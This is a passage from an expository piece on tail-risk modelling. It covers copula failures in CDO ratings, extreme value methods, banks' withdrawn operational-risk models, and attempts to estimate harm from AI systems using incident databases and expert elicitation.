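Z is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ represents factors specific to borrower i. Z and all the εᵢ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if Zᵢ falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match that borrower's individual default probability. The correlation between the Zᵢ of any two borrowers is ρ. If ρ is zero, defaults are independent, and if it is near 1, borrowers mostly survive or default together.

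Take a large pool of loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and assume that nothing is recovered from a defaulted loan. In a typical CDO, the senior tranche starts to lose money once 20% of the pool has defaulted. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that more than 20% of the pool defaults |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 23 |

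The average number of defaults is the same in every row. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.05 when the true value was 0.2 would understate the chance of a loss to the senior tranche by a factor of about 200. Raising the default rate also has a large effect. At ρ = 0.1, doubling it from 5% to 10% raises the chance of a senior loss from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 16.

Even with the right correlation, the Gaussian copula has a weakness in the tail, because the dependence between borrowers fades as their results become more extreme. Suppose that two borrowers have a correlation of 0.7 and the first has a result 2.33 standard deviations below average, which is a 1-in-100 event. The second's expected result is 0.7 times as bad, at 1.63 below average, and its actual result varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has a fair chance of being as bad as the first. If the first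 result is instead a 1-in-10,000 event, 3.72 standard deviations below average, the second's expected result is 2.60 below. The gap between them has grown from 0.70 to 1.12, but the standard deviation is still 0.71. The gap keeps widening further into the tail, so for any correlation below 1, the chance that the second result is as bad as the first falls towards zero.

The next table compares the Gaussian copula with the Gumbel copula, both with a correlation of about 0.7. The Gumbel copula is one of several that allow *tail dependence*, meaning that extreme values still tend to occur together however far into the tail they are.

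| How rare the first bad result is | Chance the second is at least as rare (Gaussian) | Chance the second is at least as rare (Gumbel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 59% |

The Gaussian and Gumbel copulas are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 pairs from each. Both values were above 2 standard deviations in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and above 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs. With so few joint extremes, even a large sample is little evidence of which copula is right. In the table, the copulas differ by a factor of two for 1-in-100 events and six for 1-in-10,000 events, and the difference grows when the event requires many borrowers to fail together.

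The three main rating agencies had all adopted the model by the end of 2004. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's put the chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share. The failure was worst for securities built out of other securities. *The Turner Review* found that ratings had ranked default risk reasonably well until structured products became too complex.

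The copula was only partly responsible for that gap. Rating agencies also had to estimate each loan's default rate, and a model with perfect tail dependence would still have failed if it assumed that house prices could only rise. Donnelly and Embrechts call the modelling and stress-testing of the American housing market totally insufficient. They also reject the claim that nobody knew about the copula's faults. One fault was visible in market prices, because each tranche of the same CDO implied a different value of ρ, which is supposed to describe the whole pool. In May 2005, after downgrades of Ford and General Motors, hedges based on the model increased investors' losses. The *Wall Street Journal* explained the model's limits on its front page.

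### How much the tail model was to blame

Haldane's figures make it possible to separate errors caused by calm data from errors caused by assuming the wrong tail shape. He compared the "Golden Decade" before the crisis with records going back in some cases to the 17th century. The decade was calm for the British economy, whose growth over the long run was about four times as variable. British banks had to test themselves against a 1-in-25-year recession, and in the worst of the 25 years to 2007 the economy shrank by 1.4%. Over the whole record, a 1-in-25-year recession is a fall of 3.8%. A longer data window would have corrected much of this error without any new theory.

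By contrast, monthly share-price returns were as volatile in the decade as over three centuries, with a standard deviation of 4.1% in both periods. But their *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was 3.8 in the decade and 62.3 over the longer period. The second figure is imprecise because a few extraordinary months can dominate kurtosis. Still, an analyst who checked only the volatility would have found nothing unusual about the recent data. By the standards of that decade, the crash of October 1987 was a 6.5-standard-deviation event.

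Dependence between assets was a problem across whole banks as well as inside CDOs. Correlations rise abruptly in a crisis, so holdings that seemed to balance each other lose value together. When Haldane recalculated VaR for large British banks on the assumption that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the typical figure rose by about 40%.

*The Turner Review* questions whether past prices can reveal this risk at all. VaR models assume that a bank is too small to affect the market. But when many banks use similar models, a year of low volatility lowers measured risk at all of them, and they all buy more. When prices fall, measured risk rises and they all try to sell, which pushes prices down further. VaR was low in spring 2007, when systemic risk was very high. The review suggests that some of what banks treated as measurable risk was uncertainty to which nobody could attach a probability,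 in which case no choice of tail distribution would have been enough.

Incentives affected how thoroughly banks looked for possible losses. Haldane recalls a meeting some years before the crisis where officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had a reason to run a severe test, because in a shock that large, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The Swiss commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that the bank's risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The two accounts are compatible, since people can sincerely believe a comforting estimate that they had no incentive to challenge. UBS also lent to its own trading desks on generous terms, which made it profitable to hold huge amounts of low-yielding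 securities.

The *Turner Review* refers to "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". Donnelly and Embrechts reply that the mathematics was not sophisticated enough. They have a good case on the copula and the assumption of normally distributed returns, because better tools existed and specialists had published warnings. Their case is much weaker on UBS's missing positions, its assumptions about selling and its cheap internal funding, which were management failures that better statistics could not have fixed.

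### Extreme value methods on market data

Most of the models that failed did not use extreme value theory, so their failure isn't direct evidence against it. McNeil and Frey published a version designed for markets in 2000. They recognised that a tail fitted to many years of returns averages over calm and turbulent periods, so the resulting VaR is too high in the first and too low in the second. Their method deals with volatility first:

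1. Fit a *GARCH* model, which forecasts each day's volatility from the previous day's volatility and the size of the latest price change.
2. Divide each day's return by its forecast volatility. The results are much closer to independent draws from one distribution, as the theory requires.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest of these scaled losses.
4. Multiply the scaled loss at the chosen level by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.

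Suppose the 99th percentile of the scaled losses is 2.6, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. If the volatility forecast rises from 1% to 3%, VaR immediately rises from 2.6% to 7.8% of the portfolio. Historical simulation would need several bad days in its window before it reacted as much.

McNeil and Frey backtested one-day forecasts on long series of daily returns, and their method did better than methods that ignored either heavy tails or changing volatility. Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella (2006) compared many ways of forecasting VaR on more than 30 years of NASDAQ index data, and a combination of GARCH and extreme value theory performed best overall. In Tran and Tran's study of the crisis, simple GARCH-type models easily beat the banks' own VaR. That result supports adjusting for volatility, but it doesn't show how much an extreme value tail adds.

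These tests covered conditions that suit extreme value theory. Shares and indices have daily market prices and thousands of past observations. McNeil and Frey's most extreme level was 99.5%, which a loss should exceed on one day in 200, so the forecasts could soon be checked. Nobody can check a forecast of a 1-in-10,000-day loss this way, because only one exception is expected in 40 years. The tests did not cover new securities without a price history, positions that take months to sell, or many assets falling together. Extreme value theory might have reduced the number of VaR exceptions at UBS in 2007, but these tests give no reason to think it would have prevented the write-downs.

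### From value at risk to expected shortfall

VaR gives the same figure whether the losses beyond it are slightly larger or ruinous. After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace it with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as 99% VaR, so the change makes a difference only when the tail is heavier. For a power-law tail, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than 99% VaR when ξ = 1/3 and about 26% higher when ξ = 1/2.

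Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the sizes of the largest losses, and 2.5% of a 250-day window is only about six days. Backtesting under the new rules still counts VaR exceptions.

Other parts of the reform deal more directly with what went wrong. Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe stress, drawn from data that go back at least to 2007, and must assume that some positions take up to 120 days to sell. For tranches like those that caused UBS's losses, banks must use a formula set by regulators instead of their own models.

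The Basel Committee published the standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019, but countries have been slow to adopt it. Canada and Japan had adopted it by 2024. In June 2025, the European Commission postponed its application in the EU by a year, to January 2027. In the United States, VaR exceptions still affected capital requirements in 2025. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that JP Morgan incurred a capital penalty for too many exceptions over 250 days. Bankers argued that the extra exceptions were unavoidable when news about tariffs was moving the markets.

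## Bank models of operational loss, from adoption to withdrawal

A market-risk model makes a new forecast every trading day, so one bad year can reveal its errors. Banks also lose money to fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, but the largest of these losses come years apart. Basel II, the international banking rules published in 2004, let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to set aside for these losses, at a tail probability one-tenth of that used for daily trading losses. The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing that permission in 2016 and did so in 2017.

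### Capital from a bank's own model

*Operational risk* is the risk of loss from failures of people, procedures or systems, or from outside events. The Basel definition includes legal losses but excludes losses from bad strategy or damage to reputation. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) reports that the term became popular after the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995. One of the bank's traders had hidden his bets in Asian markets from management, and the industry had no category for the loss.

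Basel II offered three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. A bank could hold 15% of its average gross income, or between 12% and 18% depending on the line of business. The third option, the *Advanced Measurement Approach* (AMA), let a bank use its own model, provided that the capital would cover its total operational loss in all but one year in 1,000 (the one-year value at risk at the 99.9% level). American regulators made the AMA compulsory for the largest banks.

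*Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) points out that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data from which to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss. Backtesting couldn't make up for the shortage of data. If a model's estimate is actually a 1-in-50-year loss, the bank still has an 82% chance of going ten years without exceeding it, compared with 99% if the model is correct. Ten years without a larger loss is therefore only weak evidence that the model is correct.

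### The loss distribution approach

Most AMA banks used the *loss distribution approach*, which has six steps.

1. Sort past losses by business line and type of event. Basel II defined eight business lines, such as retail banking, and seven event types, such as internal fraud.
2. For each group, estimate the average number of losses a year. The usual assumption is a *Poisson distribution*, which describes independent events that arrive at a constant average rate.
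3. Fit a distribution to the sizes of the losses, called their *severity*. Some banks fitted one curve to all the losses in a group, while others fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest.
4. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses from the first distribution, drawing a size for each from the second, and adding them up.
5. Repeat this a million times and rank the totals. The 1,000th largest is the 99.9% figure.
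6. Combine the groups, using some assumption about how far their bad years coincide.

Sorting losses into groups already involves judgement. Ames and colleagues ask whether rigging a benchmark interest rate is internal fraud or a bad business practice. The answer matters because the same large loss might have no visible effect on capital in one group and greatly increase it in another.

Few banks had enough large losses of their own to fit a tail, so Basel II required them to use three other kinds of information. The first was other banks' losses. By 2015, an industry group called ORX had pooled about 350,000 losses from 65 firms, but it removed the details to protect its members. Without those details, a bank that saw a competitor's enormous loss had no way to show that the same thing couldn't happen to it. The penalties several banks paid for rigging Libor, a benchmark rate, could therefore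 largely determine how much capital was required of banks that had no part in setting it.

The second was scenarios, in which a bank's experts imagined losses that hadn't happened yet. The third was an assessment of the bank's controls, such as staff screening and limits on access to computer systems. Both are forward-looking, but they depend on the opinions of people whose employer benefits from a low estimate. American regulators feared manipulation, and Ames and colleagues report that banks widely believed these inputs could only raise their required capital.

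### The single-loss approximation

When severity has a heavy enough tail, a terrible year is nearly always a year with one terrible loss. The chance that the yearly total exceeds some very high level x is then roughly the chance that a single loss does. Suppose a bank has N losses a year on average above a threshold τ, and that their sizes follow a power law with shape parameter ξ. The expected number of losses above x each year is

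N × (x/τ)^(−1/ξ)

For a very rare loss, this is almost the same as the probability of having one in a given year. Setting it equal to 0.001 and solving for x gives the 99.9% figure without any simulation:

capital ≈ τ × (1,000 × N)^ξ

Klaus Böcker and Claudia Klüppelberg published this *single-loss approximation* in 2005, and *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006) applies it to American banks. The bank would have 1,000 × N losses in 1,000 years, so the formula gives roughly the largest loss in that period.

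A bank with 25 losses a year above €1 million would have 25,000 of them over 1,000 years, and its capital would be €1 million × 25,000^ξ.

| Shape parameter ξ | Capital at the 99.9% level |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | €3.3 billion |
| 1.0 | €25 billion |
| 1.2 | €190 billion |

The approximation ignores the year's other losses, but they are small here. At ξ = 0.8, losses above €1 million average €5 million, so 25 of them add only about €0.1 billion to the €3.3 billion.

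The uncertainty in ξ matters far more. Ten years of data would give this bank 250 losses above the threshold. If the true ξ is 1, the standard error of the bank's estimate would be about 0.06, even if the bank knew that the tail was an exact power law. Estimates two standard errors below and above the true value would give capital of €7 billion and €90 billion. To narrow this range to a factor of two in each direction, the bank would need about 850 losses, which would take 34 years to collect.

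Errors in ξ also make capital too high on average. Because ξ is an exponent, overestimating it by 0.1 raises capital far more than underestimating it by 0.1 lowers capital. In this example, capital estimates from ten years of data would average 23% above the true figure. Estimates from two years of data, or 50 losses, would average more than three times the true figure. Zhou, Durfee and Fabozzi (2016) describe the same upward bias in the maximum likelihood method that banks used to fit severity.

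### Fits with an infinite mean

At ξ = 1 and above, a power law has no finite average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a simple example, which is 1 divided by a random number between 0 and 1. The result exceeds 10 with a probability of 1 in 10, 100 with a probability of 1 in 100, and so on. Results between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the average. Results between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they contribute another 2.3. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. An average measured from data is finite, but it tends to drift upwards as the sample grows and jumps whenever a new largest value arrives.

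A bank can't lose an infinite amount of money, or even more than it and its creditors own. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit large losses better than the alternatives do. They also warn that capping losses in the model can make the results depend on the cap chosen.

When the mean loss is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite too, because it is an average over the tail. Merging businesses also raises their total capital requirement instead of lowering it. If two identical, independent businesses merge, N doubles and the formula multiplies the capital for one business by 2^ξ. At ξ = 0.8, the merged bank needs 1.74 times the capital of one business, which is less than the two needed separately. At ξ = 1.2, it needs 2.3 times as much, so the bank could lower its requirement by splitting itself up. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*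 (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) raised these problems two years before the worst of the crisis.

Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. He found that the generalized Pareto distribution described the largest losses well, and better than conventional insurance models did. In Chen and Wang's summary, his estimates for the eight business lines correspond to a shape parameter ξ between about 0.8 and 1.4. Six of the eight estimates were above 1, two of them by more than chance could easily explain. A ξ above 1 gives the distribution an infinite mean, so the fitted model implied an infinite average loss in those six business lines.

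### Many answers from the same losses

Dutta and Perry had the internal records of seven American banks, each with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They fitted a range of severity models to each bank's losses and simulated a million years of losses with each model.

Light-tailed models, such as the exponential distribution, failed the statistical tests at nearly every bank. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the tail passed, but for more than half of the banks its mean was infinite whatever the threshold. When Dutta and Perry fitted it to the largest 5% of losses, the capital it implied for three of the seven banks exceeded the bank's total assets. Almost every threshold they tried passed the tests, so the tests could not be used to choose a better one.

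Slow convergence may explain part of this. Dutta and Perry cite simulations in which the method greatly overestimated ξ for losses that followed a lognormal distribution. They think the method could inflate capital in samples of fewer than 100,000 losses, which is more than almost any bank has.

Redrawing past losses gave much lower capital estimates, with a median of 0.27% of the bank's assets. Like historical simulation of trading losses, this method can't produce a loss larger than any in the data. Dutta and Perry preferred the *g-and-h distribution*, which stretches a normal distribution using one parameter for skew and another for tail weight. Its median capital estimate was 0.79% of assets, and its estimates were believable for all seven banks.

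That comparison depends heavily on what counts as believable. Dutta and Perry counted capital as reasonable if it was below 3% of assets, a limit they admit is arbitrary. An estimate above a bank's total assets is certainly wrong, but one of 0.79% could also be wrong, and no record of 1-in-1,000-year losses existed to check it against. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, partly because their estimates resembled those from banks' internal models, but that resemblance isn't evidence that either set of estimates matches real losses.

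El-Gamal, Inanoglu and Stengel (2006) used losses from the same data collection exercise and found that capital estimates became unacceptably low without extreme value theory, though they also warned against using it indiscriminately.

Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. The summary of a similarly titled talk, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, calls many of the difficulties "insurmountable" and suggests changing the rules instead. Opdyke and Cavallo (2012), in *Estimating operational risk capital*, traced much of the difficulty to maximum likelihood, which assumes that losses are independent draws from one distribution. Operational losses clearly aren't, and even modest departures from the assumption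 can badly distort the result. Opdyke and Cavallo also found that the method tends to overestimate capital, sometimes dramatically, even when the assumption holds.

Another difficulty is that banks usually record only losses above some minimum size. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) gives an example with three estimates, all based on a lognormal curve. Ignoring the missing small losses put the 99.9% figure at 8,400 units. Allowing for them raised it to 18,000, and also allowing for uncertainty in the fitted parameters raised it to 51,000.

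Ames and colleagues describe a real case in which a wide range of lognormal curves fit an American bank's losses almost equally well. Depending on the curve, the required capital could just as easily have been $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Deleting the largest losses would have made the estimate more stable, as it does in much of statistics, but it would also have removed most of the information about the tail.

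### Modelled capital and the losses that came

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion closing the unauthorized positions of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. For the bank in the worked example, a single loss at least that large should occur about once in 1,600 years if ξ is 0.8, once in 200 years if it is 1.0 and once in 48 years if it is 1.2. One loss can't settle which value is right, but this one makes 0.8 harder to believe, since a trader at Barings had already hidden large losses.

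Ames and colleagues collected disclosures from 16 large non-US banks that published AMA results early, including Société Générale. Their operational risk in 2008 was $559 billion of *risk-weighted assets*, the total to which regulators apply the minimum capital ratio. At the basic ratio of 8%, that required about $45 billion of capital, an average of $2.8 billion per bank. Kerviel's positions lost about $7.2 billion at the exchange rate of the time, more than twice that average. Société Générale's own requirement may have been higher than the average, but the gap is large for capital meant to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

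The standard model failed in a different way on the legal costs of the mortgage crisis. In 2012, five large mortgage lenders agreed to a $25 billion settlement over their treatment of borrowers. According to Ames and colleagues, American regulators' penalties on financial institutions totaled $31.3 billion that year, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. The model treats each loss as independent of the others, and the number of losses as independent of their size. But in the mortgage crisis, one set of lending practices led to many lawsuits at many banks, with huge claims. A heavier tail would have raised the estimates, but it wouldn't have represented the common cause.

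The models reacted only after the losses had occurred. Once a record loss enters the shared data, refitted models tend to produce higher capital requirements, including for banks that had already fixed the weakness behind it or never had it. Operational risk rose from 9% to 13% of risk-weighted assets at the 16 banks between 2008 and 2012. At eight large American banks, the median share was 24% in mid-2014. Ames and colleagues doubt that American banks had twice as much operational risk, and think it more likely that the models approved there gave more conservative estimates.

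### The withdrawal

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing the AMA and the two simpler methods. It argued that the AMA's complexity and the wide range of models in use had produced capital figures that nobody could compare and that had eroded confidence in banks' reported strength. Schwartz (2016), in *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management*, quotes a further complaint that the existing methods had left some banks with too little capital.

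The Committee adopted a revised version in December 2017. The new method starts with a *business indicator*, a measure of a bank's size based on its income from interest, fees and trading. The bank holds 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The formula then multiplies this base amount B by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

where e is about 2.718 and L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a base amount of €1.47 billion. If it loses €98 million in an average year, L equals B, the multiplier is 1 and capital stays at €1.47 billion. Adding one loss of €4.9 billion to its ten-year record would raise the multiplier to 1.78 and capital to €2.6 billion.

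That is a much smaller response than many fitted tails would produce, and any two analysts with the same accounts will get the same answer. The formula does not estimate a bank's own 1-in-1,000-year loss.

Peters and colleagues objected to the 2016 version of the formula, which had somewhat different coefficients. They simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks of constant size and risk, and found that required capital could still more than double from one year to the next. A ten-year average is unstable when one loss can outweigh all the others, so the formula still had the problem in a milder form. They also noted that the formula was developed from an earlier proposal, which the Committee had calibrated by fitting loss distributions to many banks and applying the single-loss approximation. They preferred to keep internal models and standardize how banks built them.

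The final rules let each country fix the multiplier at 1, which removes both the instability and any effect of a bank's past losses on its capital requirement. The European Union and the United Kingdom chose this option. The new method has applied in Canada since 2023 and in the EU since January 2025, although the European Commission was still adopting some of the method's technical standards in 2026. The United Kingdom has set January 2027 as its start date.

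The United States has been slower. Regulators proposed a version in 2023 and dropped it in March 2026, when they issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan had no deadline. In *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) expected this to make it harder for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare. Clancy's *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (2026) reports that the plan would also let banks in the third and fourth US size categories opt out.

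### What the models' defenders say

Some critics of the AMA wanted to repair it. Ames and colleagues suggested that regulators, who can see every bank's data, should set the shape of the severity tail, ξ, and leave each bank to estimate only the scale. All banks would then use the same ξ, but the regulator's choice could be wrong for all of them at once. They also suggested estimating a less extreme level, such as 95%, and multiplying the result by a fixed factor. In the worked example, this would reduce the gap between ξ = 0.8 and ξ = 1.2 from a factor of nearly 60 to about 10. But the right multiplier also depends on ξ, so most of the uncertainty would move into the multiplier, which the regulator would have to pick.

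The models are easier to defend for the work they required than for the capital figures they produced. To run a model, a bank had to record its losses consistently, and Ames and colleagues think that recording even modest losses can make staff more aware of operational risk. They also value scenario analysis, because experts who work out how a large loss could happen will often notice a missing control that the bank might otherwise discover only after a disaster. *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk* reports a compatible result from a case study of one large institution, in which modeling suggested that active management could bring substantial savings.

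This evidence is thin. It is mostly practitioners' experience, and the case study's savings come from a model of losses, not a comparison of banks that did and didn't do the work. The argument is still plausible because it doesn't depend on estimating the tail correctly. If people in a workshop find a way for a trader to hide his positions, the bank can fix that weakness whether the loss would have come once in 48 years or once in 1,600.

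## Loss models applied to harm from AI systems

A bank's operational-risk model combines how often losses occur with how large they are. To turn the probability of a harmful output into an estimate of harm, a modeller also needs to know how often such an output hurts anyone:

expected yearly harm = queries per year × probability of the output × chance that the output leads to harm × average size of the harm

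If a model answers a billion queries a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous output, it produces about 365 dangerous outputs a year. If 1% of them lead to harm, there are about 3.7 harmful events a year. At a hypothetical average cost of $1 million each, the expected loss is $3.7 million a year. The 1% must be the rate of harm among people who receive the output. Many of them will have asked for it, so the rate for ordinary users would be too low.

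The developer knows the number of queries, but the other three factors are estimates. Suppose the 95% range for each is a factor of ten either way, and the errors are independent and log-normal (normally distributed on a logarithmic scale). The 95% range for the product is then a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, either way, which in the example is $68,000 to $197 million. If the three errors were perfectly correlated, the factor would be 1,000.

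If $3.7 million is the middle estimate, the average over the whole range is about eight times as high, at $29 million, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it.

Measuring the output probability perfectly would only reduce the factor of 54 to 26, because better sampling or extrapolation can't remove the uncertainty about what happens after the model replies.

### Incident databases

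Banks had records of their own losses. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of public incident databases, and their incident counts differ widely. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, while *RiskNet* (2026) sorts about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and collection methods. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database, which includes alleged harms and near misses, with the OECD's monitor, which has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. Because so many harms go unreported, the framework treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem is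 serious but not that a risk is acceptably small.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extended the OECD's monthly incident counts, which began at about 20 in 2018, and projected around 1,000 incidents a month by 2030 in an average case and more than 2,500 in the worst case. Such growth could come from wider use of AI, more failures per use or more press coverage. Neither the counts nor the projections can be converted to a probability per query without the number of uses.

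The databases contain even less information about the size of losses. The MIT tracker rates severity from 0 to 5, but a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so a modeller can't fit a distribution of money losses to the ratings. In a study of self-driving vehicles, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of incidents were negligible or minor and only three were substantial. By comparison, Coles fitted a tail to 152 days of heavy rain and still got a wide range. *RiskNet* finds that the number of news reports per incident has a heavy tail that roughly follows a power law, but that number measures publicity rather than loss.

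McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, had much better data on financial losses, drawn from the records that 36 large American banking groups file with the Federal Reserve. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of staff with AI skills was associated with 24% higher operational losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group. Extreme losses were also more frequent. To test whether AI was the cause, they used each bank's existing hiring links with universities strong in AI research, which affect how easily it can recruit AI staff, and the relationship held. But the study measures staff, so it can't show how many losses began with a model's output.

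Even a company that records every loss may not know which ones AI caused. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports few confirmed AI losses so far and a large "grey area" of cyber attacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI's role is hard or impossible to prove.

Some modellers borrow or invent the missing numbers. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using loss distributions from comparable processes until enough AI data exist. Its example is a delivery business in which AI takes over forecasting, warehouse picking and transport. Borrowing a distribution is reasonable for familiar failures, such as a late parcel, but its tail comes from the old process and may not match the extreme losses AI could cause.

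*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates a company's yearly losses from an attack that corrupts the training data of a ranking system. The expected loss is $55,884. Because the extremes of the simulated distribution were unstable, the calculation drops the best and worst tenth of simulated years and takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. That is only about the 86th percentile of the original distribution, so losses would exceed it in roughly one simulated year in seven.

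### Expert estimates of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to replace missing data with expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind,

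expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is also a product, because an attacker must complete every step, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines, so small improvements compound. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts put the chance of successfully creating malware at 25% without a language model and 30–35% with one. The same relative improvement on each of five steps would make the whole attack about 2.5 to 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

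The team first estimated each factor without AI, from published reports and expert review. It then asked how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks from two benchmarks, up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. A program then repeatedly drew values from all the ranges to get a distribution of yearly damage.

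The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The drop occurred partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average even where the central estimate barely changed.

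On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

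Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet compared the models with real incidents. The figures are also a poor guide to extreme losses, because the experts gave ranges for average damage and the team fitted curves with a fixed maximum. The team expects damage per attack to have a heavy tail, however.

These models cover whole attacks rather than single outputs. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, so they leave out the chance that it refuses. Murray and colleagues say that another factor could represent how often attackers get past the safeguards. Elicitation probabilities could help estimate that factor.

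### Whether to split the question

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary, doubts that multiplying many narrow estimates works better than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. If an attack becomes very profitable, more people will attempt it, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more to stop it. An expert forecasting total damage can allow for both responses, unlike a fixed formula. Fabien adds that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, the formula hides their disagreement.

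SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. It cites older studies in which splitting a question into parts improved the answers, but concedes that the gain might be lost when the separate estimates are multiplied together. SaferAI hopes to ask experts for both a direct estimate of the total and estimates of its parts, to see how far the two resulting totals differ.

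Dependence between the factors is another difficulty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that ten factors have 45 pairs that could be correlated. Most current risk models assume no correlations, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the correlations requires asking experts for more estimates, which may be inaccurate.

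Expert forecasts of the worst events can't be scored because there are no outcomes to compare them with. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the probability of one. By the rule of three, if a type of event hasn't happened in 30 years, its yearly probability is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. That bound is far too high to be reassuring, and it applies only if AI hasn't changed the risk.

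### Insurers

Insurers must price a risk or decline to cover it, and many are declining to cover harm from AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that thousands of American general liability policies now carry a standard exclusion for generative AI. EconoFact cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement. That case concerned how Anthropic obtained books for training, so no estimate of output probabilities would have included it.

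In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research group, more than 90% of firms wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Firms that had suffered severe failures were especially keen, which worries insurers because a price based on the average firm would attract the riskiest ones.

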